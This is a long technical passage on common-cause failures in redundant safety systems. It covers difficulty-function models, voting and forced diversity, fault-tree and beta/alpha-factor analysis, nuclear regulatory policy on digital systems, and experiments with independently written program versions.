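Nobody had measured a difficulty function when Eckhardt and Lee wrote their paper, so they chose one they thought reasonable to see how large the effect might be. They assumed that on 98.98% of inputs, no version fails. On the remaining 1% or so, θ ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, and each value is half as common as the one below it, so only one input in 100,000 has the highest value. A single version then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000.

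The system in the calculation runs an odd number of versions and follows the majority. With five versions, the failure probability falls by a factor of about 100. If the versions failed independently, it would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. The designers would need 17 versions instead of 5 to bring the failure probability below one in a billion.

Very reliable versions have the same problem. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's assumed distributions, 99,999 inputs in 100,000 cause no failures at all, and the remaining one has θ = 0.05, so a single version fails on one input in two million. If failures were independent, three such versions would bring the failure probability far below one in a billion, but in the model it takes nine to get below that level. When Eckhardt and Lee shifted the distribution towards harder inputs, with θ up to 0.15, the number rose to 21.

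These numbers are illustrative, and a different assumed distribution would change them. Still, the assumptions were fairly mild, since at least 85% of versions succeed on even the hardest input. A project that can afford three or perhaps five versions would gain much less reliability than it would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting can also increase the risk, because it helps only when each channel is more likely to be right than wrong. If each channel fails with probability θ in a given condition, a 2-out-of-3 vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. At θ = 0.2 this is 0.104, so voting roughly halves the risk. At θ = 0.5 it is 0.5, and voting makes no difference. At θ = 0.6 it is 0.648, so three channels are worse than one. With five channels the probability rises to 0.683, and at this θ it approaches 1 as more channels are added.

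The reversal occurs only with voting. If either of two channels can do the job alone and a failed channel stops, the pair fails with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so redundancy still helps.

Three channels with majority voting can fail more often than a single channel even when the average failure rate is low. Suppose that freezing fog occurs on 1% of demands, that each airspeed channel fails in fog with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that the channels never fail otherwise. A single channel then fails on 0.6% of demands, and the voted trio fails on 0.648%. An engineer who assumed that failures were independent across all demands would predict about 0.011% for the trio and would add two channels, making the aircraft slightly less safe.

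If channels fail independently, voting helps whenever their average failure probability is below 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee give a stricter criterion for dependent channels, based on θ, the probability that a channel fails under a given condition. Voting improves reliability on average if θ never exceeds 0.5, or if it does so rarely enough that every range of θ above 0.5 is no more probable than its mirror image below 0.5. Systems that don't meet this criterion may still benefit from voting, but this depends on the case.

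As the number of voting versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of demands on which θ exceeds 0.5, plus half the share on which it is exactly 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no number of versions brings the failure probability below that limit. In another, seven versions bring it below the limit, but adding more raises it again. In the freezing-fog example the limit is 1%, so a single channel, which fails on 0.6% of demands, is more reliable than a very large vote.

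For the drone in severe weather, θ is only 0.2, so voting does help there. Across all weather, a voted trio fails about 1,043 times per million demands, compared with 2,990 for a single channel and 27 for a trio whose channels fail independently.

### Channels with different weak spots

So far both channels have had the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, examined what happens if they do not. Their model describes forced diversity, in which a project requires its teams to work differently, for example in different programming languages or with different test methods. Each method of development has its own difficulty function, θ_A for channel A and θ_B for channel B, and the formula becomes

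P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, measures whether the two functions rise and fall together. It is positive if channel B tends to be weak in the same conditions as channel A. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if B tends to be strong where A is weak. The pair then fails less often than independent channels would.

Suppose that fog occurs on 1% of demands, glare from a low sun on another 1%, and clear conditions on the remaining 98%. Channel A fails with probability 0.2 in fog and 0.001 otherwise. Channel B fails with probability 0.2 in glare and 0.001 otherwise. Each channel still fails 0.299% of the time, as before, but the chance that both fail is now

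0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000005,

or about 5 per million. Independence would give 9, and two channels that were both weak in fog would give 401.

However, the joint failure rate falls below the independent prediction only in favourable circumstances, such as the example's assumption that fog and glare never occur together. If they occurred independently, they would coincide on one demand in 10,000, when both channels would be weak, and the rate would rise to exactly the 9 per million that independence predicts. A small overlap in the channels' weaknesses also raises the rate. If channel B failed in fog with probability 0.01 instead of 0.001, the pair would fail about 23 times per million demands, which is more than twice the independent figure but still far below 401.

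Littlewood and colleagues doubt that negative covariance has much practical use, because they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to image classifiers, states that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated, but the theory shows only that they may do so.

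Forced diversity can improve reliability even without a negative covariance. If designers have no reason to prefer a pair of type A to a pair of type B, a mixed pair is on average more reliable than either. Littlewood extended this result from software to hardware, where the two types might come from manufacturers with different test procedures. He illustrated it with a hypothetical record, adapted from Hughes, of 20 demands on a system with two components of each type. He treated each pattern of failures as a separate environment, which he admits is unrealistic. The estimated failure probability was 0.091 for a pair of type A, 0.076 for a pair of type B and 0.066 for a mixed pair. The mixed pair was the most reliable, but its failure probability was still more than twice the 0.029 expected if failures were independent.

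With more than two channels, the best mix of types depends on how the system combines the channels. If one working channel is enough, Littlewood and Miller show that designers should use all the available types and divide the channels among them as evenly as possible. For example, with five channels and three equally good types, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three of A, one of B and one of C.

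For 2-out-of-3 voting they found no comparably simple rule, and diversity can make failures more frequent. Suppose that fog, glare and heavy rain each occur on 1% of demands and never together. Channel A always fails in fog and glare, B in glare and rain, and C in rain and fog, and none fails at any other time. Each channel fails on 2% of demands, so a system of three identical channels would also fail on 2%. The diverse system fails on 3%, because two of its three channels fail in each condition. If it could identify the one working channel in each condition and follow it, it would never fail.

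A pair's reliability depends on how reliable each channel is as well as how different the channels are. Littlewood and colleagues point out that pairing channel A with a very different but much less reliable channel B can be worse than using two copies of A. Designers seldom know the difficulty functions well enough to make this trade-off with confidence. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, describe the choice of the most effective practices as an open question.

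### One steady channel and a worst case

The covariance is also zero if only one of the two difficulty functions is constant. If channel A fails with probability 0.003 in all weather, the two channels fail independently however badly fog affects channel B, because a failure of A is no evidence about the weather. A designer who cannot make every channel insensitive to the environment may therefore gain a lot by making one of them so.

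*The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) used the covariance formula to find a worst case for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One of the system's two channels contained only hardware, and engineers could estimate how often it would fail for each of fewer than 20 types of demand. The other channel also contained software, for which they could estimate only an average failure probability. The worst case arises if the software's failures all occur on the types of demand where the hardware-only channel is most likely to fail.

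The drone shows how this works. Suppose that channel A's failure probabilities are known to be 0.2 in severe weather and 0.001 otherwise, but that for channel B only the average of 0.299% is known. In the worst case, all of B's failures happen in severe weather, where it must then fail 29.9% of the time. Both channels fail together with probability

0.00299 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 598 times per million demands. The engineer can defend this number without knowing anything about how weather affects B. It is some 67 times the figure for independence, which is the price of knowing only an average.

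### Assumptions behind the formulas

The calculations use a fixed distribution of conditions. If severe weather became five times as common, as it might in winter, each of the original drone channels would fail 3.7 times as often, and the pair would fail five times as often, or about 2,001 times per million demands. Engineers who know θ for each condition can correct for this by changing the weights, but those who have measured only a yearly average cannot. Littlewood considers it an advantage of the hardware model that evidence about components is separate from evidence about how often each environment occurs.

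Eckhardt and Lee also assume that successive inputs are independent. This assumption suits a reactor protection system, which may wait months between demands, better than a flight controller that reads its sensors many times a second. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long period of operation, such as a whole flight, as a single demand. Modelling every control cycle separately would require knowing how failures on successive readings depend on each other. The model would also have to account for each program's stored values, because a fault can change them and leave two programs working from different information.

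The assumption that channels fail independently within each condition is wrong if the conditions are defined too broadly. "Severe weather" with θ = 0.2 might combine light fog, in which the channels never fail, and dense fog, in which each fails with probability 0.4. If the two are equally common, the drone's joint failures double from about 401 to about 801 per million demands, although each channel's average is unchanged. The effect of droplet size on iced propellers showed that such variation is realistic. Bishop and colleagues warn that their worst case becomes too optimistic if failure probabilities vary within a demand type. For image-recognition networks, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that failures remained correlated even among images of similar estimated difficulty.

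The results are also averages over all the versions that developers might have produced, while an aircraft carries particular ones. In the table of four programs, P and S never fail on the same input, while Q and R fail on exactly the same inputs, so using both Q and R is no better than using either alone. The average of 0.37% describes neither pair. Estimating θ for software requires many separately written versions of the same program, but a real project has two or three at most. Estimating it for hardware is easier, because many similar components usually work in a few environments and their failures are recorded.

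Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers must measure the dependence between their versions instead of assuming there is none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends this advice to generative models that write and check software, and adds that developers should measure again whenever they update a model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of software agents that share a model.

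Finally, Eckhardt and Lee assume that the voter never fails and always identifies the majority. A real voter can fail like any other component, and it needs a threshold for how far two readings may differ before they count as a disagreement. On China Airlines flight CI202, false alarms from a comparison of this kind shut down all three flight computers.

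## How engineers find and quantify common-cause failures

The formulas for varying conditions require the failure probability of every channel in every condition. Engineers seldom have those numbers, so they use a rougher method. They draw a fault tree, search for causes that affect several of its branches, choose a simple model for the causes the tree cannot show, estimate the model's parameters, and add defences. The nuclear industry has documented much of this procedure, for instance in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992).

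### Drawing the fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. For the delivery drone, the top event is the loss of both channels, so an AND gate joins channel 1 and channel 2. Under each channel, an OR gate joins the failure of its airspeed probe (with a probability of, say, 0.0005), its battery (0.0003) and its computer (0.0002). These add up to one failure in 1,000 demands. If the channels share nothing, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities and gives one in a million.

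Now suppose that both channels draw on the same battery. With S for a probe failure, C for a computer failure and B for the battery failure, the tree becomes

(S₁ + B + C₁) × (S₂ + B + C₂) = B + (S₁ + C₁) × (S₂ + C₂),

where + means "or" and × means "and". The battery stands alone on the right because its failure is enough to bring down both channels. The probability is now 0.0003 + 0.0007², or about 300 per million, which is 300 times the earlier figure. Analysts call each smallest combination of failures that causes the top event a minimal cut set. In a redundant system they look first for cut sets with a single member.

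A fault tree contains only the failures that someone thought to include. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe a series of faults in the emergency shutdown systems of boiling-water reactors. The designers had assumed that the air supply to these systems would fail completely, which would have been safe, and had not properly considered a partial failure. Poor drainage or an air fault could leave water where it hindered control rod insertion. In one case, 76 of 185 supposedly independent rods did not go in fully. The drone's fault tree has a similar gap if its battery branch covers only a dead battery, because a cold battery may still deliver power at too low a voltage.

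### Looking for causes that reach several branches

Engineers usually draw fault trees from system schematics, which show how parts connect but not where they sit. In *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) argue from their work at the aircraft maker Saab that schematics are not enough when many systems share the cramped space inside an aircraft. Civil aviation engineers therefore add a common cause analysis to the fault tree. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* sets out the three-part process.

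In the zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment. According to AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction*, they check equipment installation, interference between neighbouring systems and possible maintenance errors. The particular risks analysis starts from an outside event, such as fire, leaking fluid, lightning or a bird strike, and follows its simultaneous and cascading effects through the aircraft. The common mode analysis compares redundant components with each other. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* lists design errors, manufacturing, maintenance and software as the sources of shared failures that the analysis covers.

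Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers the analysis of dependent failures, according to ISO. Engineers use this analysis to determine whether a single event or cause can defeat elements that are supposed to be independent, as exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains. Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* shows a typical worksheet, with one tab for cascading failures and another for common-cause failures. Engineers first name the elements and explain why they chose them.

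The table gives one invented icing entry for each analysis. The first three are about the drone, and the last is about a car that brakes automatically when its camera or its radar detects an obstacle.

| Analysis | Entry for icing | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety | Two heated airspeed probes share a bay in the nose. Meltwater from one runs into the other's drain and freezes again. | Move one probe to the wing. |
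| Particular risks | In ten minutes of freezing fog, ice blocks the probes and coats the propellers. The motors draw more current, the voltage drops and the flight computer may reset. | Turn back when ice appears. Power the computer separately. Test the whole aircraft in an icing tunnel. |
| Common mode | Both probe heaters switch off above 0 °C and use the same model of thermometer. At −1 °C, a shared calibration error of 2 °C leaves both probes cold. | Control one heater by the current it draws instead of by temperature. |
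| Dependent failures (car) | Common cause: freezing rain covers the camera's window and the radar's cover. Cascading: the window heater overloads a fuse that also supplies the radar. | Detect blocked sensors and limit the speed. Give the heater its own fuse. |

Entries like these lead to design requirements and tests. They do not measure how often the remaining shared causes will lead to failures, and they cover only the causes the analyst thinks of. Wyman and Johnson's account of the Salem nuclear plant shows how small an overlooked cause can be. The circuit breakers meant to shut down the reactor needed lubrication on their pivots but did not get it. In time the springs became too weak to overcome the friction, and none of the breakers would trip on low voltage.

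### The beta factor

Analysts include some common causes, such as a shared battery, individually in the fault tree. Others are too numerous or too vague to draw one by one, such as a bad production batch, a misleading maintenance manual or weather nobody planned for. Analysts cover these by assigning a number to a group of components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes such a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

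The simplest such number is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also strike its redundant partners. If a channel fails with probability Q, it fails from a shared cause with probability βQ and on its own with probability (1 − β)Q. For two channels, either of which can do the job, this gives

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 1/1,000 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if the failures were independent. The squared term contributes less than 1% of the total, so for a given Q the result is nearly proportional to β.

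A third channel reduces only that small term, so the chance that all channels fail drops from 100.8 to 100.0 per million demands. That would hardly justify the added weight on a drone. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, as in this example, and concludes that identical units beyond the second or third usually add little.

Littlewood cites an example from Bourne and colleagues of a system with 2-out-of-3 voting that must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. If its components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of 0.018. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit drops to about 0.005, so the designers need components that fail less than a third as often.

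The allowance itself is uncertain, since Bourne and colleagues claimed to have data for values of β anywhere between 0.07 and 0.4. For a voted trio, the formula is

βQ + 3[(1 − β)Q]² − 2[(1 − β)Q]³,

and a β of about 0.19 reproduces their limit of 0.005. At β = 0.07 the limit would be 0.010, and at β = 0.4 it would be 0.0025. Two engineers who chose values from opposite ends of the range would order components that differ fourfold in reliability for the same system.

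### Partial failures and shocks

In a group of three or more, the beta model treats every shared cause as fatal to the whole group. Real causes often stop at two components. The alpha-factor model allows for this by counting failure events of each size:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Here m is the size of the group, and nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause.

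Suppose that operators of drones with three airspeed probes have recorded 100 failure events. One probe failed in 95 of them, two failed in 3, and all three failed in 2. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. A 2-out-of-3 vote would have failed in five events, and a system that needs only one good probe would have failed in two.

A beta factor calculated from the same record gives the wrong number of failures for both systems. The record contains 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 individual probe failures, 12 of them shared, so β is about 0.11. The beta model groups the 12 shared failures into four losses of a complete trio, which is one fewer than the correct count for the voting system and double the correct count for the other.

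Alpha factors can also differ by cause. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, developed a version of the model that accounts for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report such estimates from American reactors. They sort failures into five groups by cause, including an environmental group that covers abnormal temperatures, radiation, vibration, electromagnetic interference and debris. For one category of motor-driven pumps installed in pairs, the estimated chance that a failure event involves both pumps is 1.1% for all causes together and 3.5% for environmental causes, which is consistent with the two-weather example.

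Ma and colleagues still advise against using the cause-specific values for now, because the estimates pool dissimilar components and the categories often match poorly with the deficiency the NRC is assessing at a particular plant.

Shock models describe the shared cause itself. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks strike a group with some frequency, and each shock makes each component fail with probability p, independently of the others. If the shock is severe weather on 1% of demands and p is 0.2, all three channels fail on

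0.01 × 0.2³ = 80 per million demands,

and exactly two fail on

0.01 × 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 960 per million.

These figures match those in the two-weather example for three channels, apart from the few failures in fair weather. A shock of this kind is the same thing as a stress state.

Shocks that damage nothing tend to leave no record, so analysts infer how often shocks occur from the pattern of failures. In this example, double failures outnumber triple failures by 12 to 1. In the model, this ratio equals 3(1 − p)/p, so p = 0.2. Dividing the triple-failure rate of 80 per million by 0.2³ then recovers the shock frequency of 1%. Some versions of the model add lethal shocks, which destroy the whole group. One lethal shock per 10,000 demands would raise the triple-failure rate from 80 to 180 per million.

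### Where the numbers come from

Ma and colleagues' values come from nuclear operating experience. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database for the NRC of common-cause failures at American commercial reactors. It updates the estimates every five years, using the latest 15 years of data.

The database recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year. From 2017 to 2020 it recorded 13, or about three a year, and only two of those were complete failures of a group. The decline is good for reactor safety, but it leaves less data for estimates. The laboratory starts from a prior, a general estimate based on many components, and adjusts it to the record of the particular component. With fewer events, the result depends more on the prior, which varies by component type. The priors for strainers are two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators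 are 40 to 70% lower. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and think it may need a new method.

The records may also miss shared causes. Wyman and Johnson point out that many common-mode failures look random because slight differences in manufacture, surroundings and use spread them over time. Only a closer look reveals the shared mechanism. Relays of one widely used type failed at many nuclear plants because coil parts cracked or melted or because vaporised insulation settled on the contacts. An analyst who recorded these as separate random failures would have underestimated β.

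A new kind of drone has no such record, and records for pumps in reactor buildings are a poor guide to how probes fail in freezing fog. For such cases, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist. It appears in Annex D of the standard's sixth part (IEC, 2010), which covers how to quantify common-cause failures in hardware. The engineer answers 37 questions on eight kinds of defence, including separation, diversity and environmental testing, as Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. Each answer earns points, and the total determines β, which is lower when the defences are better.

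O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* sets out the scoring for a related checklist, BETAPLUS. In one of its two columns of points, putting the channels on separate circuit boards earns up to 85 points, separate racks up to 90, and separate rooms or buildings up to 95. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 points, and pairing a processor with hardwired electronics earns up to 70.

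Unlike a borrowed value, a β from a checklist reflects the designer's choices, but the checklist gives a defence the same points whatever the threat. Separate rooms protect well against a fire in one of them but poorly against a heatwave. The drone's computers could get full points for separation even if all its probes ice up in the same cloud. For a stress that affects the whole system, an estimate of θ, the channel's failure probability in that condition, is more informative than a general score.

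### Does beta stay the same?

Engineers who replace a component with a better one often keep the old β. Littlewood doubts this is safe. He suggests that, in the worst case, making single channels more reliable does little to reduce their common-cause failures, so β rises as the components improve.

Better parts might make independent failures ten times rarer in the pair with Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1 but leave shared failures unchanged. Each channel would then fail with probability 0.00009 + 0.0001 = 0.00019, and β would rise to 0.53. The pair would still fail about 100 times per million demands, but an engineer who kept β at 0.1 would predict 19.

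Littlewood also gives the opposite argument, that the methods that make components more reliable may also find shared faults. In 1996 he saw little hard evidence for either argument. The American reactor data show a decline in common-cause failures, which counts against the worst case, in which they stay constant. The decline does not show that β has stayed constant, because single failures may have declined at a different rate.

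β also changes with the weather. In the two-weather example it is about 0.13, but it rises to about 0.18 if severe weather becomes five times as common. An engineer who updated each channel's failure probability but not β would predict about 1,530 joint failures per million demands instead of 2,001. A β measured over a mild year is therefore too low for a hard winter, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed.

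### The standard defences

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, discusses root causes and coupling factors. A root cause is why a component fails, and a coupling factor is why several components are exposed to that cause together. For the two nose probes, the fog is the root cause, and their identical design and neighbouring positions are the coupling factors.

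Heaters, shielding and parts with a wider temperature range protect against the root cause. Most other standard defences weaken the coupling. Jones recommends components of different technologies from different manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location. Wyman and Johnson give the example of a reactor's emergency cooling pumps, some of which run on electricity and others on steam. They also warn that very good quality control can make matters worse, because it makes all units alike, including in their faults.

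Each defence works against only some causes. The two blocked sensors on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan were on opposite sides of the fuselage. That arrangement protects against a bird strike, but the workers rinsed both sides. A rule against servicing both sensors in the same session would have been a better defence against that cause.

The timing of tests also affects how long a common-cause fault stays hidden. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides formulas for channels tested at the same time and for channels tested at staggered times. Suppose that a hidden fault disables both channels of a pair at once and that engineers test each channel once a year. The fault goes unnoticed for six months on average if both tests fall on the same day, but for three months if the tests are six months apart and a failed test leads to an immediate check of the other channel.

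Identical copies of a program can have a weak kind of diversity if they receive different inputs. Ashmore and colleagues describe feeding the copies data from sensors at different points on the airframe, in the hope that a rare combination of values will cause only one of them to fail. The gain is limited because working sensors on the same aircraft measure nearly the same thing.

Every defence adds its own parts or procedures, so the analyst then has to revisit the fault tree. For example, two probe heaters on one battery would add a new cut set if a short circuit in either could disable the battery.

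### Software without a failure record

Analysts estimate beta factors and alpha factors from hardware that has failed many times. They have far fewer software failures to count, and software lacks the small differences that usually make hardware units fail at different times. Wyman and Johnson report that several redundant controllers at the Turkey Point nuclear plant were meant to stop their self-tests if the plant needed its diesel generators. A programming error prevented this, and all of them were testing themselves when the demand came. The plant discovered the problem during a test.

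The NRC already required reactor designers to ensure that natural phenomena do not disable the protection system by affecting its redundant channels when, in 1993, it adopted a separate policy for digital systems. Under that policy, if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse means of performing that function or an equivalent one. The NRC's staff later asked for more freedom to use risk information, as Veil explains in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, and the Commission approved an expanded policy in May 2023.

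The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the agency's reviewers in assessing common-cause failures in digital systems. It states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. It also notes that unexpected external stresses can trigger a hidden design defect in several redundant parts at once, as Ariane 5's trajectory did. Reviewers therefore concentrate on the consequences, and the applicant calculates how the plant would respond if the failure happened.

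The applicant has to consider unwanted actions as well as failures to act. At the South Texas plant, a software error produced a false coolant temperature reading of 568 °F when the true value was 530 °F, and the reactor protection system tripped. Nobody was in danger, since the reactor had not yet started up for the first time. The NRC warns that if emergency cooling starts only partially but is falsely indicated as successful, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it had not started at all.

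One of several ways to remove a potential failure from further consideration is to build diversity into the digital system. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts may not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat that function. The NRC applies the same restriction to engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect both parts.

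Another is exhaustive testing, which means testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every executable path through the logic. This is feasible only for very simple devices. A device with two 16-bit inputs has about 4.3 billion input combinations, which a rig running a million tests a second would cover in 72 minutes. Adding a third 16-bit input would extend the test to almost nine years, and neither time includes testing sequences of inputs.

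Applicants can also propose other techniques, such as a watchdog timer, which puts the equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. The timer must not depend on the software it monitors. For less important equipment, such as the control room chiller, a reasoned argument that failure is sufficiently unlikely may be enough.

If the applicant cannot rule the failure out, it must either provide another way to cope with the failure or show that the consequences are tolerable. The backup can be an existing system, a new one or a manual action by the operators, provided that it works in time and the same failure is unlikely to disable it. For events expected during a plant's life, the NRC limits radiation releases to 10% of the applicable dose guideline and allows no breach of the cooling circuit's pressure boundary. The control room must in any case have independent, diverse displays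 and manual controls for the most critical functions, unless the applicant shows that a different approach is equally safe.

Since 2023, applicants have also been able to argue that a common-cause failure adds too little to the plant's overall risk to need a diverse backup. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is. An applicant could avoid this problem by assuming that the software always fails when needed and showing that the risk is still small. An applicant who assumes a lower probability has to defend it. The NRC cautions that some plant risk models leave out details of digital hardware and software and some of the links between systems.

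According to the NRC, one published method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked, and an applicant should not rely on it alone. Ashmore and colleagues report that the aviation software standard DO-178C says the degree of difference between two programs usually cannot be measured.

In 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide common-cause parameters for digital systems after all. Ma and colleagues had no results to report by July 2026, but they distinguish two problems that people often confuse. In the first, redundant copies of a program fail together, much like the two pumps in the classical case. In the second, one digital system fails and disables all the equipment it controls. For the second problem, they recommend including the connections explicitly in the risk model, as with the drone's shared battery, instead of accounting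 for them with a factor.

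## Whether independently built programs and trained models fail on different inputs

When software has no failure record, engineers often rely on diversity, which means having two teams write the same program separately in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. In two large studies, this reduced joint failures by a factor of about 50 to 100 for a pair of good programs, which is useful but a far smaller reduction than independent failures would give. There is less evidence on trained models, and it is less encouraging. Most of it comes from image classifiers and language models rather than controllers.

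### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voter selects the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list systems that already relied on pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could not have detected cases where both versions made the same error.

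Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write part of a simple missile defence system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in its specification. Students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

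Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 27 programs, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. They ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million such events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

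The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The average was 702 failures per million. But the failures clustered on the same inputs:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the versions had failed independently at their measured rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence.

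The overlap in failures varied greatly between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. If failures were independent, this pair would be expected to share 0.3 failures. Versions 6 and 22, also from different universities, shared 15 failures, where 11 would be expected. Someone who had tested only that pair might have concluded that separately developed programs fail independently.

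Averaged over all pairs, two versions failed together on 13 inputs per million. This is 54 times less often than a single version failed, but 36 times more often than would be expected if failures were independent. When one version failed, the other also failed 1.8% of the time. This gives a beta factor of about 0.018, well below the 0.1 used for hardware in the drone example.

Knowing the faults in each version does not reliably predict which versions will fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This shared mistake made several versions fail on the same input only eight times. More than one programmer also handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all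 37 of those inputs.

In a questionnaire, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits the idea of a difficulty function, in which some inputs are hard for everyone.

### The dispute over the method

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the Knight and Leveson experiment, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their arguments in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the programs were classroom work on a small problem, written without a prescribed development method and tested too little. They expected a rigorous process to remove most of the faults before acceptance. As evidence, they cited a later UCLA experiment in which teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed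 before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults rather than failures. In their own experiment, many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, so counting identical faults can miss most of the joint failures. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programming teams little room to differ.

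In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which formed an identical pair. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones. This may be because, as Knight and Leveson argue, the people who design the tests are likely to share misunderstandings that are common among programmers.

An experiment led by NASA is harder for the critics to dismiss because it used a method closely related to UCLA's and Kelly himself took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, and the team ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. A single version failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the improvement was about eighteenfold. Groups of three failed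 there on about 40 inputs per million, compared with the roughly one per million expected if versions failed independently.

The critics were right that students are not aerospace engineers, and Ashmore and colleagues make the same complaint about this line of research. They describe one evaluation with professional programmers, by Anderson and colleagues in 1985. It used recovery blocks, in which a second version runs only if the first version's output fails a check. In a naval command system of about 8,000 lines of code, the recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The evaluators thought weaknesses in their prototype recovery mechanism had limited the result.

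Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates aircraft need. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, and do so independently, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking that would take more than 10,000 times as many runs as Knight and Leveson made, and their million inputs occupied fifteen computers between May and September 1984.

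### Tens of thousands of programmers

The Online Judge, a programming website started by Miguel Revilla at the University of Valladolid, later supplied a much larger sample. It publishes problems and automatically marks submitted solutions. About half of the contributors lived in Asia and a quarter in Europe, and most were between 18 and 25. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written for a single problem, then repeated the analysis on 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

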